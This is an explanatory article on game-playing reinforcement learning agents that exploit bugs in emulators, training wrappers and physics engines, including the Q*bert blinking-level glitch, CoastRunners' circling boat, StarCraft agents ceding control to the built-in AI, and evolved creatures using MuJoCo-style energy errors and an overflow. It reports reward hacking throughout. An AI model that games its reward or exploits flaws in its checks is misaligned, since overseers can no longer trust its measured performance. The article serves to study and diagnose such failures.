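# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents exploit bugs in emulators and physics simulators

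## How games and simulators produce a reward, and where a bug can enter

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers often train agents in software because a simulated game or robot costs little, runs faster than real time and does no harm when it fails. These games and simulators contain bugs, as all software does, and agents have repeatedly found and exploited them to earn reward. One Atari agent scored nearly a million points by exploiting a glitch in the game Q\*bert, and agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator learned to ride on top of boxes. Judging such cases requires knowing the steps that produce the reward and which of them contained the fault.

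### Agent, policy and return

The program that learns is the agent. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action. The game or simulator, which the field calls the environment, responds by moving to a new state and issuing a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps what it observes to an action; in most of the cases that follow it is a neural network. An episode is one playthrough, from a reset to the end of the game or to a time limit, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Training searches for a policy that makes the following quantity large:

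J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, and Σ adds up the rewards of all the steps in an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now, while setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted total. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers commonly train agents on the discounted sum, because that tends to work better, but evaluate them on the undiscounted score.

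Gradient-based reinforcement learning uses a record of the agent's actions and the rewards that followed to adjust the policy's parameters, making better-rewarded actions more likely. An evolution strategy adds random noise to the parameters, scores each variant on whole episodes rather than single actions, and moves the parameters toward the variants that scored best. For example, in *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tried 798 variants of an Atari-playing network in every round and, in their main runs, built the next network from a weighted average of the best 50. In both methods, only rₜ conveys what the designers want. If the goal of a game is to finish a race but finishing does not change rₜ, J(π) has no term for finishing.

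### One time step in an Atari game

Much of the research on game-playing agents has used the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, made its games available to researchers through a software package of the same name. The agent picks one of 18 joystick actions, and the package passes it to Stella, an emulator, which is software that imitates the console so the original game program can run on a modern computer. The game program is typically two to four kilobytes and has 128 bytes of working memory for positions, lives and score. It runs for one frame, a sixtieth of a second of play, updates the memory and draws a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high. Another layer of code then reads the score, subtracts the previous frame's score and gives the agent the difference as its reward. If the score rises from 400 to 425,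 the reward is 25.

This layer is part of the training wrapper, the code that passes observations, actions, rewards and episode ends between the agent and the game. Developers have to write parts of it separately for each game. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that the score has to be read from each game's memory and that each game has its own conditions for ending. Some games also need a time limit. Bellemare and colleagues included one because an agent playing Tennis could otherwise keep a match going forever by refusing to serve.

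Researchers usually add more processing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a common setup in which the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame and receives the last four processed images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Many systems also replace each reward with its sign, so gains of 10 points and 1,000 points both become 1. The agent therefore trains on a slightly different game from the one on the cartridge, even when all the code works as intended.

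### One time step in a physics engine

A physics engine is software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. It keeps no score, so the reward has to come from the bodies themselves. MuJoCo, the engine in several of the best-known exploits, advances the simulation in small time steps of length h. The order of operations in MuJoCo's *Computation*, the part of its documentation that covers the mathematics, begins with the position of every body. The engine searches for bodies that touch or overlap and draws up a list of contacts. It then adds up the forces from motors, springs and damping, and solves for the contact forces that keep the bodies apart. The result is an acceleration:

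a = M⁻¹(τ + f − c)

M is the inertia of the bodies, τ is the applied forces, f is the forces from contacts and other constraints, and c combines gravity and the effects of rotation. The integration step comes last and turns the acceleration a into movement. In its simplest form, the new velocity is the old velocity plus h·a, and the new position is the old position plus h times the new velocity.

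Half Cheetah, a standard test task, shows how a reward comes out of this. It is a flat, two-dimensional running robot with six driven joints, and the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives the full rule (the foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training environments). The agent sets six torques, each between −1 and 1. The engine applies them for five steps of 0.01 seconds, and the environment then computes

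reward = (x′ − x) / 0.05 − 0.1 · (sum of the squared torques)

where x and x′ are the horizontal positions of a point on the robot before and after the action. A robot that moves ten centimetres forward in that time earns 2, minus at most 0.6 for effort. An episode lasts 1,000 actions, or 50 simulated seconds, and does not end early if the robot falls over. The rule has no term for legs or gait. A cheetah that slid along on its back at the same speed, with the same torques, would earn exactly as much.

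### The intended and the implemented environment

The intended environment is the game or physical world as its designers meant it to behave, and the implemented environment is that world as the running code makes it behave, bugs included. The agent trains only in the implemented environment. Machado and colleagues write the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a as p(s′ | s, a), and the reward rule as a function r(s, a, s′). The average in J(π) runs over the transitions that the code produces, whether or not the designers intended them.

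A reward is computed correctly if it equals what the written rule gives for the state reached in the environment as implemented. Suppose a fault in the contact calculation throws the Half Cheetah five metres forward within a single 0.05-second action. The correct reward is 5 / 0.05 = 100, minus the penalty for effort. A reward of 2 would be an error, even though real robots do not jump like that. A reward can be correct in this sense whether or not anyone wanted the agent to reach that state.

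The intended environment is less well defined than the implemented one. Designers seldom describe it in full, and for a forty-year-old cartridge one has to infer it from ordinary play. This causes little trouble in most of the reported cases, since few people would think a programmer meant a platform game to give endless points on a finished level. The concept is still useful for separating bug exploits from other reward hacking. Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way the designers did not want, and a bug exploit is the kind in which the reward comes through a difference between the implemented and the intended environment.

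### Four places where things go wrong

**The scoring rule.** The best-known failure of a scoring rule involved no bug. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had used Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents, to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

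A boat that follows the course leaves each target behind, while a boat in the lagoon keeps hitting the same three targets for as long as the episode lasts. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a malfunction. The targets reappeared as part of the game, and the score counted the hits correctly. The environment was implemented as intended, but the researchers wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The case is therefore reward hacking without a bug exploit.

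DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based scheme gives every state a value and rewards the agent only for the change in that value, suitably discounted, so going round in a circle brings no lasting gain. The diagnosis is right about the incentive but fits the history less well, because the researchers added no shaping reward and just used the game's existing score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also file CoastRunners under flawed rewards in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, though they wrongly call it an Atari game. There were milder examples in real Atari games years earlier. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat their learning agents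 in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, since an agent that hardly plays loses no points.

**The dynamics of the game or engine.** The reward rule may be sensible, but the game or simulated world does not behave as intended. In an Atari setup, the fault may be in the original game program, where a person with a 1977 console could trigger it too, or only in the emulator. The Q\*bert glitch and box surfing in hide-and-seek both belong in this category. In each case the score in memory does go up, or the simulated body does reach its new position, and the reward is computed correctly.

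Physics engines depart from the physical world even when their code has no mistakes. MuJoCo's documentation describes several such departures. Contacts are soft, so bodies can sink into each other a little before the engine pushes them apart. For collisions, the engine replaces a complicated shape with its convex hull, the shape shrink-wrapping would give it, but still displays the original. A bowl therefore looks hollow but collides like a solid lump, unless the user has split it into convex pieces. Too long a time step makes a simulation unstable, and some ways of integrating the forces on a fast-spinning body add energy that has no physical source. Long steps also affect collisions. At 0.01 seconds per step, a body moving at ten metres per second covers ten centimetres between collision checks, which is more than the thickness of many walls. An engineer would call most of these approximations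 rather than bugs, but the distinction makes no difference to an agent rewarded for distance. Behavior that earns reward through either one counts as a bug exploit if the designers meant the simulation to follow real physics.

Emulators and physics simulators are also highly repeatable. Machado and colleagues explain that early versions of the Atari package were fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produced the same game. MuJoCo gives identical results for identical states on the same version and hardware. An agent that has triggered a bug once can therefore trigger it again by repeating the same actions from the same start, which lets training reinforce those actions consistently.

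**The training wrapper.** The code around a game can also introduce a bug. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents controls units in small StarCraft II battles. Rewards were rising, and the researchers took this for progress. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the wrapper gave them control. Outside it, StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent took back command of the units and fought competently on the agents' behalf. The reward correctly measured success in battle, but that success came from the built-in program rather than the agents.

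The researchers repaired the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classed the same behavior as a flaw in the reward if the team had instead penalized the agents for leaving the area. They acknowledge that their division between flawed rewards and flawed environments is fuzzy, and it partly depends on which repair was chosen. Whether the reward was computed correctly is a more stable test because it doesn't depend on the later repair. For wrappers, the answer varies. A fault in how the wrapper passes on actions, observations or episode ends leaves the reward correct for the states reached, but a fault that alters the reward on its way to the agent makes it incorrect. Deliberately replacing rewards with their signs is not a fault of this kind, because the replacement is then part of the written rule.

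**The reward check** is the code that decides whether a rewarded event has happened, and an error there makes the reward differ from what the rule specifies. There was such an error in Ant, a standard benchmark task with a simulated four-legged robot. The rule gives a bonus of 1 for every time step in which the robot is "healthy", which by default means that its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and all its state values are finite numbers. According to the version history in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the code before version 5 gave the bonus on every step, healthy or not. Under the default settings an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added only one undeserved bonus per fall. Even so, the maintainers report in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that robots learn faster since the correction. The same release fixed a penalty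 for hard contacts that had always come out as zero. The maintainers estimate that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used this family of environments.

Researchers can find errors in a reward check by recording the states, applying the written rule to them by hand, and comparing the result with the reward the agent received. They would find no error this way for the circling boat, the StarCraft teams, or a robot thrown forward by a faulty contact, because the reward in those cases follows the written rule. To find these exploits, they have to watch what the agent does.

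## The Q*bert scoring glitch found by an evolution strategy

Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg found the Q\*bert glitch by watching their agents play. OpenAI had shown the year before that an evolution strategy could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning on Atari games, and the Freiburg team wanted to know whether a much simpler method from the 1970s, which they call the canonical evolution strategy, would do as well. They compared 24 pairs of training runs across eight games. The simpler method did significantly better in 9, worse in 7, and about the same in 8. On Q\*bert, one of its policies scored close to a million points without ever reaching the second level.

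### The canonical evolution strategy

Gradient-based methods usually try out new behavior by adding randomness to the agent's actions rather than to the policy's parameters. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (Karpathy, Salimans and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and evolution strategies as "guess and check" on parameters.

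The Freiburg network had about 1.7 million parameters, written together as θ. Each round of training changed them in four steps:

1. For each of 798 variants, the program draws a random number for every parameter. It multiplies this noise, εᵢ, by a step size σ and adds it to θ.
2. Each variant plays one episode, always taking the action that its network rates highest. The program keeps only the total score.
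3. The program sorts the variants by score and discards all but the best μ = 50.
4. It averages the noise of those 50, with more weight on the higher ranks, and adds σ times this average to θ.

The last step, with j as the rank, is

θ_new = θ + σ · Σ wⱼ εⱼ

wⱼ = [log(μ + 0.5) − log j] / Σₖ [log(μ + 0.5) − log k]

where both sums run over the ranks from 1 to μ. With μ = 50, the best variant gets 8.2 percent of the weight, the tenth 3.4 percent and the fiftieth 0.02 percent. These weights depend only on the order. A variant that comes first with a million points gets 8.2 percent, and so does one that comes first by a single point.

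The team originally included a standard procedure for adjusting σ during training. With so many parameters and at most a few thousand rounds, σ hardly changed, so they left the procedure out of their description.

They ran the training three times for each game, on 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current policy and the other 399 evaluated two variants each, for a total of 798 variants per round, or about 800,000 episodes in a thousand rounds. An episode ended when the game was over, even if the agent had lost lives before then, or after 25,000 steps of four frames each, nearly 28 minutes of play. Each episode began with a random number of "no-ops", up to 30, in which the agent left the joystick alone, so that the games did not all start identically. After training, each final policy played 30 games.

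### Baiting Coily and the blinking pyramid

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its color, and the level is complete when every cube has the target color. A purple enemy called Coily chases the player.

One policy collected some points and then stopped working on the level. Instead, it repeatedly let Coily come right next to it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily jumped after it and died, and the game awarded points for the kill. This trick exploits a bug too, because the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described this as a known bug in the conference version of their paper, later in 2018. In their first account, from February 2018, they had thought that the jump cost a life and that the points for killing Coily were enough to earn a new one, which would have made the trick an odd use of the rules, like the boat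 circling in CoastRunners.

Atari Compendium, a website that catalogs tricks and bugs in Atari games, describes the older form of the trick as a jump to the right off the top of the pyramid with Coily close behind. It lists the Freiburg agent's form, a jump to the left from a block near the top, as a similar but separate glitch. Luring Coily to its death is a normal part of the game, and the only fault is the missing penalty for the jump. In the arcade original, luring Coily to its death earns 500 points, according to Pixelated Arcade, while turning a cube to its final color earns 25.

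In the more famous exploit, the agent completed the first level and then kept hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game should have moved to the second level, but instead the cubes began to blink and the score shot up. The researchers called this an in-game bug and did not know its cause.

The agent kept gaining points for as long as it stayed in the blinking level, so its final score mostly reflects the time limit. A million points in 28 minutes is roughly 36,000 a minute, so a five-minute limit would have kept the score below 200,000. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the same effect in easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies and its score grows in proportion to the time allowed.

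### What the reported scores imply

The table gives the Q\*bert results of Chrabaszcz and colleagues for the canonical method and for their own re-implementation of OpenAI's. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over 30 games. The hours are how long training would have taken on 800 processors. Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted each column separately, so a row does not show one run's progress over time.

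| | Canonical, 1 hour | Canonical, 5 hours | OpenAI's method, 1 hour | OpenAI's method, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Lowest run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

No single game is likely to have scored anywhere near 263,242. The authors report that 22 of the 30 games gave a low score, which leaves 8 in which the glitch worked. Suppose that all 8 scored the same amount, H, and that the other 22 all scored L. The mean and the standard deviation then fix both numbers:

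(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) · √(8/30 · 22/30) = 433,050

The solution is H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100 if the reported figure is the standard deviation of these 30 games themselves. If it was calculated with the common formula that divides by 29 rather than 30, H is about 969,000 and L about 6,500. Both values of H fit the paper's description of a score close to a million, and in both cases the glitch accounts for at least 98 percent of all the points.

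Assuming equal scores within each group barely affects the estimate of H. The 30 games totaled 7.9 million points, so the 8 successful ones averaged at most 987,000, even if the others scored nothing. If the others had scored 16,000 each, the successful games would still have averaged 943,000. The estimate of L is much less reliable, because a one percent change in H moves it by several thousand points.

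The success rate of 27 percent (eight out of 30) is also uncertain, because with so few games a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 44 percent. On average the policy scored almost 16 times as much as the next best run, which reached about 16,673 points nearly every time. In most games, however, it probably scored less than half as much as that run, so someone comparing typical games rather than averages would have preferred the policy without the glitch. The remaining run ended at 5,137, lower than any of the three had scored after one hour, so further training made the policy worse in at least one run.

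According to the Atari Compendium, the Q\*bert score counter rolls over to zero at 100,000. If the training wrapper subtracted each score from the next, every rollover would produce a large negative reward, and no return could exceed 100,000. Toromanoff and colleagues found sudden negative rewards of this kind in some Atari games. Returns near a million therefore mean either that the Q\*bert counter has more digits than the Compendium suggests or that the wrapper corrected for the rollover.

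### Game program or emulator

Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original, said "This certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way, according to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reported that Davis made the remark on Twitter and added that he could not say much about other versions. The agent played the Atari 2600 version, which Dave Hampton had programmed, so Davis's remark does not establish whether the fault was in Hampton's program or in the emulator.

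The glitch also occurs on a real console, so the fault most likely lies in the game program rather than the emulator. Some players at first suspected the emulator. In a discussion that LS650 (2018) opened on the AtariAge forum, a user called Atariboy thought faulty emulation was more likely than a game state nobody had ever seen. This was a reasonable guess, since the Arcade Learning Environment used an old version of Stella. But by late March 2018 another player, gsampson35, had triggered the glitch on a real console and posted a video, as he reported in a thread that mckafka99 (2018) had started. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also mention a reproduction on the original console in their published version.

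According to gsampson35, the trick is to follow the agent's pattern, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move, keeping to the bottom two rows. The Atari Compendium confirms that the pause matters, reporting that a player who copies the agent's moves exactly, on a console or in Stella, gets a red Coily instead, after which the next level begins normally. The exploit depends on the timing of one jump. The random no-ops change the timing at the start of each game, which may be why the policy failed in 22 of its 30 games. This explanation would also fit the results of the re-implemented OpenAI method, whose policies never triggered the glitch and scored exactly the same in all their test games despite the no-ops.

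The BBC also reported that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks. This is wrong about the baiting and doubtful about the blinking level. One forum user recalled seeing the blinking level once on real hardware. Another, FujiSkunk, had seen it often enough to recognize it as a bug, usually after tugging at the joystick while the game counted out the end-of-level bonus. These memories are weak evidence because people reported them after watching the agent's video. But FujiSkunk also remembered that Coily was always on the board when it happened, which fits the most detailed diagnosis available.

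That diagnosis came from a forum user called ChildOfCv, who returned to LS650's thread in July 2020. The game keeps the countdown timer for the end-of-level bonus in a single memory location. The locations just before it hold the horizontal positions of falling objects and enemies, one for each row of the pyramid except the top one. Coily moves by counting down through numbered animation states. At state 7 he picks his next cube, and at state 0 he jumps to it. When a level ends, the game freezes him by setting the state back to a high number. If he has picked a cube but not yet jumped, he counts down through state 7 a second time, picks again, and moves two cubes at once.

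In the agent's pattern, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. ChildOfCv guessed that the double move takes Coily past the bottom row into a row that does not exist. The game would then write his horizontal position to the next location in memory, which holds the bonus timer. It would keep overwriting the timer before it could reach zero, so the level would never end and the game would keep awarding bonus points. This would also explain why Coily disappears from the screen while the sound of his jumps continues. The explanation is plausible, and this kind of programming error is common, but ChildOfCv called it "just theory" and had not yet been able to watch the memory while the glitch was running.

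### Why this method found the glitch

Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies behave differently from traditional reinforcement learning, and that on some games these strategies "learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". Unclipped rewards, episodes that spanned several lives, and the ranking of total scores could have helped. The team did not test any of these features separately, so their effects have to be judged from how they work and from other agents' results.

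Clipping replaces each reward with its sign or limits it to the range from −1 to 1, so it in effect rewards a Q\*bert agent for the number of times it scores, regardless of the points. The Freiburg team did not clip rewards and saw the effect in other games. Their best Space Invaders policy hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared, and their Alien agent went after an item that made it invincible, then waited for enemies where they enter the game. A preference for large rewards could also explain the baiting of Coily, since killing Coily is worth as much as 20 cubes at the arcade's values but only as much as one after clipping.

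Even with clipped rewards, the blinking level would probably have earned more than ordinary play. It gave close to a million points over 25,000 steps, or about 40 points per step. If the points arrive in small amounts, as the theory about the bonus timer implies, they could amount to many thousands of clipped rewards. A game of 16,673 points, earned at 25 points a cube, contains fewer than 700.

When an episode spans several lives, an agent can learn to sacrifice one life for a later gain. Atariboy described the agent's video as showing Q\*bert jump off the bottom row three times in quick succession, then complete the level on the last life. An agent whose training episodes ended with the first lost life could not have learned that whole sequence. Toromanoff and colleagues note that the deep Q-network (DQN), which made Atari games a popular test for gradient-based methods, was trained that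 way. But the lost lives may have been unrelated to the glitch. FujiSkunk doubted that the number of lives mattered, and later instructions for triggering the glitch stress the pause after the level.

The time limit may matter more. OpenAI's original evolution strategy scored only 147.5 on Q\*bert after an hour, far below the re-implementation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to their fixed limit of 25,000 steps, which from the start of training favored policies that do well in long games, whereas OpenAI adjusted the limit during training. With a long limit, a policy that finds an endless source of points has time to outscore the others. The limit cannot be the full explanation, because half-hour limits were also common for gradient-based agents.

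Ranking ignores the size of a score, so the million points gave the glitch no more weight than any other first place. But the canonical method builds the next policy from only the top 50 of 798 variants and scores each variant on a single game, so a variant that triggers the glitch once ranks at the top even if it would fail in most other games. The best variant gets 8.2 percent of the total weight in the canonical method, compared with about 0.25 percent in OpenAI's method, which uses the ranks of all 798 variants. This could make the canonical method quicker to pick up a rare success, but three runs per method are too few to test that hypothesis.

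The re-implementation of OpenAI's method is a partial control. It also ranked scores and used the same step limit and several lives per episode, but none of its three runs came near the glitch score, so these features are not enough to produce the glitch reliably. Three runs are too few to show that the canonical method is better at finding bugs. If both methods had a one-in-three chance of finding the glitch in each run, OpenAI's would still miss it in all three runs about 30 percent of the time.

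A gradient-based agent may have reached the glitch first. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the whole range of possible returns rather than just their average. Four months before the Freiburg study, one variant of QR-DQN scored 572,510 on Q\*bert, while another, with only a different formula for prediction error, scored 26,646. The score alone is not enough to identify how the agent earned it, but the blinking level is a more likely source than baiting Coily, which seems too slow. At 500 points each, the agent would have needed a kill about every second and a half throughout a half-hour game.

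QR-DQN trained with DQN's procedure, which clips rewards and ends an episode at the first lost life, and did not rank whole episodes. If its score did come from the blinking level, an agent can find the bug without an evolution strategy or any of the conditions proposed as explanations. Recordings of QR-DQN's games could show whether the score came from that level.

The Q\*bert case nevertheless became known as a story about evolution. It appears under the heading "Unintended Debugging" in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. Dharna and colleagues argue in their sequel that such surprises are common to complex learning systems. That fits how these methods work, since any method that tries unusual behavior and repeats what scores well can find a bug of this kind. The methods differ mainly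 in which bugs they are likely to find. Noise in the parameters gives a policy that behaves oddly but consistently for a whole game, while noise in the actions produces brief departures from the agent's usual behavior. OpenAI found that random networks almost never pick up the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, though random actions occasionally do. FujiSkunk apparently triggered the Q\*bert bug just by jiggling the joystick at the right moment.

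Montezuma's Revenge also has a bug that gives endless points. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it was found by a tree search, which explores by branching out from states it has already reached. If the character jumps left from a rope in the middle room of a level and touches the platform where a skull patrols, the game takes away the character's key and gives a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and collect the reward again. The bug kept the search stuck in one level, so the researchers wrote a detector that recognizes the room by comparing part of the screen with stored images.

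## Impossible movement in physics engines, from evolved creatures to MuJoCo

A bug in a physics engine can give a simulated body extra speed or height that didn't come from its motors or from falling, much as the Q\*bert glitch gave an agent extra points. Tasks for simulated robots usually reward speed, distance or height, so these bugs often increase the reward directly. Researchers who evolved virtual creatures ran into this problem in the 1990s, and in 2021 a group tuning agents for MuJoCo reported a robot that cartwheeled so fast that the simulator broke down.

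Checking energy can also help distinguish engine errors from movement that merely looks odd. On level ground, with nothing pushing it from outside, a real robot cannot gain more kinetic and potential energy than its motors supply as work. If a simulated robot does, the engine has added the difference. The test misses some errors, since a body can pass through a wall without gaining energy.

### How a time step can add energy

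A physics engine computes the forces at one instant and applies them for a whole time step, although real forces change continuously. A weight on a frictionless spring shows what this does to energy. Let q be the displacement of the weight and v its velocity. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²q, where ω sets how fast it swings back and forth. The simplest way to compute the next state, explicit Euler integration, uses only values from the start of the step:

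q′ = q + h·v

v′ = v − h·ω²·q

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²q²). Putting q′ and v′ into this formula makes the mixed terms cancel and leaves

E′ = (1 + (ωh)²) · E

A real frictionless spring would keep E constant, but in the simulation E grows at every step, regardless of the weight's position or velocity. With ω = 50 per second, or about eight swings per second, and h = 0.01 seconds, each step multiplies E by 1.25. After ten steps, a tenth of a second of simulated time, E is about 9.3 times its original value, and after a full second it is about five billion times its original value. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, E still grows by 28 percent every tenth of a second.

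MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler. Its documentation includes the method only for teaching and calls semi-implicit Euler, which moves the body at its new velocity, "strictly better". When semi-implicit Euler simulates the same spring, released from rest with the same time step, the energy swings between 0.80 and 1.33 times its starting value without drifting. The energy stays bounded as long as h is less than 2/ω. At h = 0.01 seconds, the energy of a part that vibrates faster than about 32 times per second grows without bound.

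MuJoCo's long-standing default, which the documentation calls Euler, combines the semi-implicit method with special treatment of joint damping. Damping should always remove energy, but a long time step can reverse its effect. Suppose a joint moves at velocity v and damping slows it at a rate of b times its velocity. If the engine computes the damping from the velocity at the start of a time step of length h, the new velocity is (1 − hb)·v. When hb is 3, the joint ends the step moving backward at twice the speed, with four times the energy. MuJoCo's default computes the damping from the velocity at the end of the step, which gives v/(1 + hb), or a quarter of the old speed here. According to a copy of the changelog on PyUp, a site that tracks software releases, the developers planned to replace this default with a newer method called implicitfast, which treats more of the velocity-dependent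 forces this way.

Fast rotation remains difficult to simulate because the parts of a jointed body pull on one another more strongly as it spins faster, and those forces change direction as it turns. The documentation describes a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges under both Euler and implicitfast, although fourth-order Runge-Kutta, a more elaborate method, conserves its energy well. An ellipsoid rolling down a slope also diverges under Euler. The developers excluded some rotational forces from implicitfast partly because rapidly spinning mechanisms are uncommon. That is reasonable for most robots, but an agent rewarded for speed may end up spinning rapidly.

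Errors of this kind were still turning up in 2026. MuJoCo 3.8.1, released on May 11, switched off one method for spinning bodies whenever air or water resistance was active, because it caused energy gain. A later change replaced that method, and spinning free bodies "no longer gain energy", according to the changelog. These are true engine errors, though the developers recorded them as numerical faults rather than as exploits by an agent. In September 2026 they also added an experimental integrator that computes contacts and movement together. It keeps stiff springs stable at time steps far beyond the usual limit, but adds some damping.

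### Soft contacts and the force that ends an overlap

Collisions are the other main source of free energy. MuJoCo's documentation gives both physical and computational reasons for using soft contacts. All real materials deform a little, and perfectly hard contacts would make some forces impossible to calculate from motion, such as how hard a robot is pushing against a wall that does not move.

The engine measures the distance r between two surfaces and counts it as negative when they overlap. It then computes a target acceleration, as if a spring and a damper sat between them:

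a_ref = −b·u − k·r

Here u is the speed at which the surfaces are separating, k is the stiffness of the virtual spring and b its damping. The contact moves the body's acceleration toward this target. For a single contact the result is approximately

a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free

where a_free is the acceleration without the contact, and d, called the impedance, lies between 0 and 1. A perfectly hard contact would need d = 1, which MuJoCo does not allow. With d = 0.9 and k = 2,500 per second squared, for example, a box resting on the floor sinks about 0.4 millimetres into it.

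MuJoCo solves for all the contact forces together and takes the motors and other applied forces into account. Simpler engines attach an ordinary spring and damper to each contact and ignore the applied forces, so they introduce an error at each step and then have to correct it. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this is why such models are unstable.

A simulated body can gain energy from an overlap because it can enter the overlap without doing the work of compressing the spring. The body moves freely until a collision check finds it inside the floor, when it can be as deep as its speed times the time step h. At that depth, an undamped spring with the same stiffness, k = 2,500, stores up to (ωh)² times the body's kinetic energy, where ω = √k = 50. For h = 0.01 seconds this is 25 percent, so if the engine computed the rest of the bounce accurately, the body would leave the floor with up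 to a quarter more energy than it had on arrival. MuJoCo's damping term counteracts this, but the body can gain more energy if the contact model has less damping or the time step is longer.

Other engines have the same trade-off. DART's documentation lists instability, missed collisions and noisy contacts among the effects of large time steps. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a soft formulation like MuJoCo's, which allows small constraint violations so that the simulator stays stable when the steps are large.

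### Evolved creatures that used engine errors

Some of the earliest reported exploits came from evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidates with high scores and discard the rest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several of these exploits under the same heading as the Q\*bert case. The researchers who ran the experiments helped write the paper, so the reports are firsthand, but they are short and give few measurements.

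In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. When he tried to breed swimmers, some moved through the water at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when a part moved fast. If the method was explicit Euler, the energy added per step grows with the square of the frequency, as in the spring example, so twitching twice as fast adds four times as much energy per step.

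Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code. When a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the engine threw it into the air. After Sims fixed both bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body, using shorter steps for bodies with more cells on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran with long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between collision checks, and the engine pushed them out again. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

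The number of cells was a poor guide to a safe time step, because the stability limit depends mainly on how stiff and how light the parts are. In a chain of equal weights joined by equal springs, the highest vibration frequency is only about 40 percent greater for an endless chain than for two weights. The heuristic also let evolution alter the time step by changing the number of cells. To reduce sinking, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. The extra damping reduces the energy that overlaps yield, and the other two changes make deep overlaps rarer.

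In a case from 1997, programs evolved by Robert Feldt exploited a numerical overflow in a simulator. The programs controlled the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Good scores required a safe stop with little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected many generations of slow improvement, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. After finding no error in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. The evolved programs had created a force so large that the number no longer fit in memory and rolled over to zero, and the simulator treated zero force as no stress.

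It is unclear from the account whether the simulator used that zero only to score the landing or also to move the aircraft. If the zero affected only the score, the reward check was faulty and produced an incorrect reward. If it also affected the aircraft's movement, the dynamics were faulty, and the program received the correct reward for an impossible landing.

Some exploits do not require free energy. NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train teams of robots through evolution while the game was running. Players were supposed to place walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the developers blocked this exploit, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

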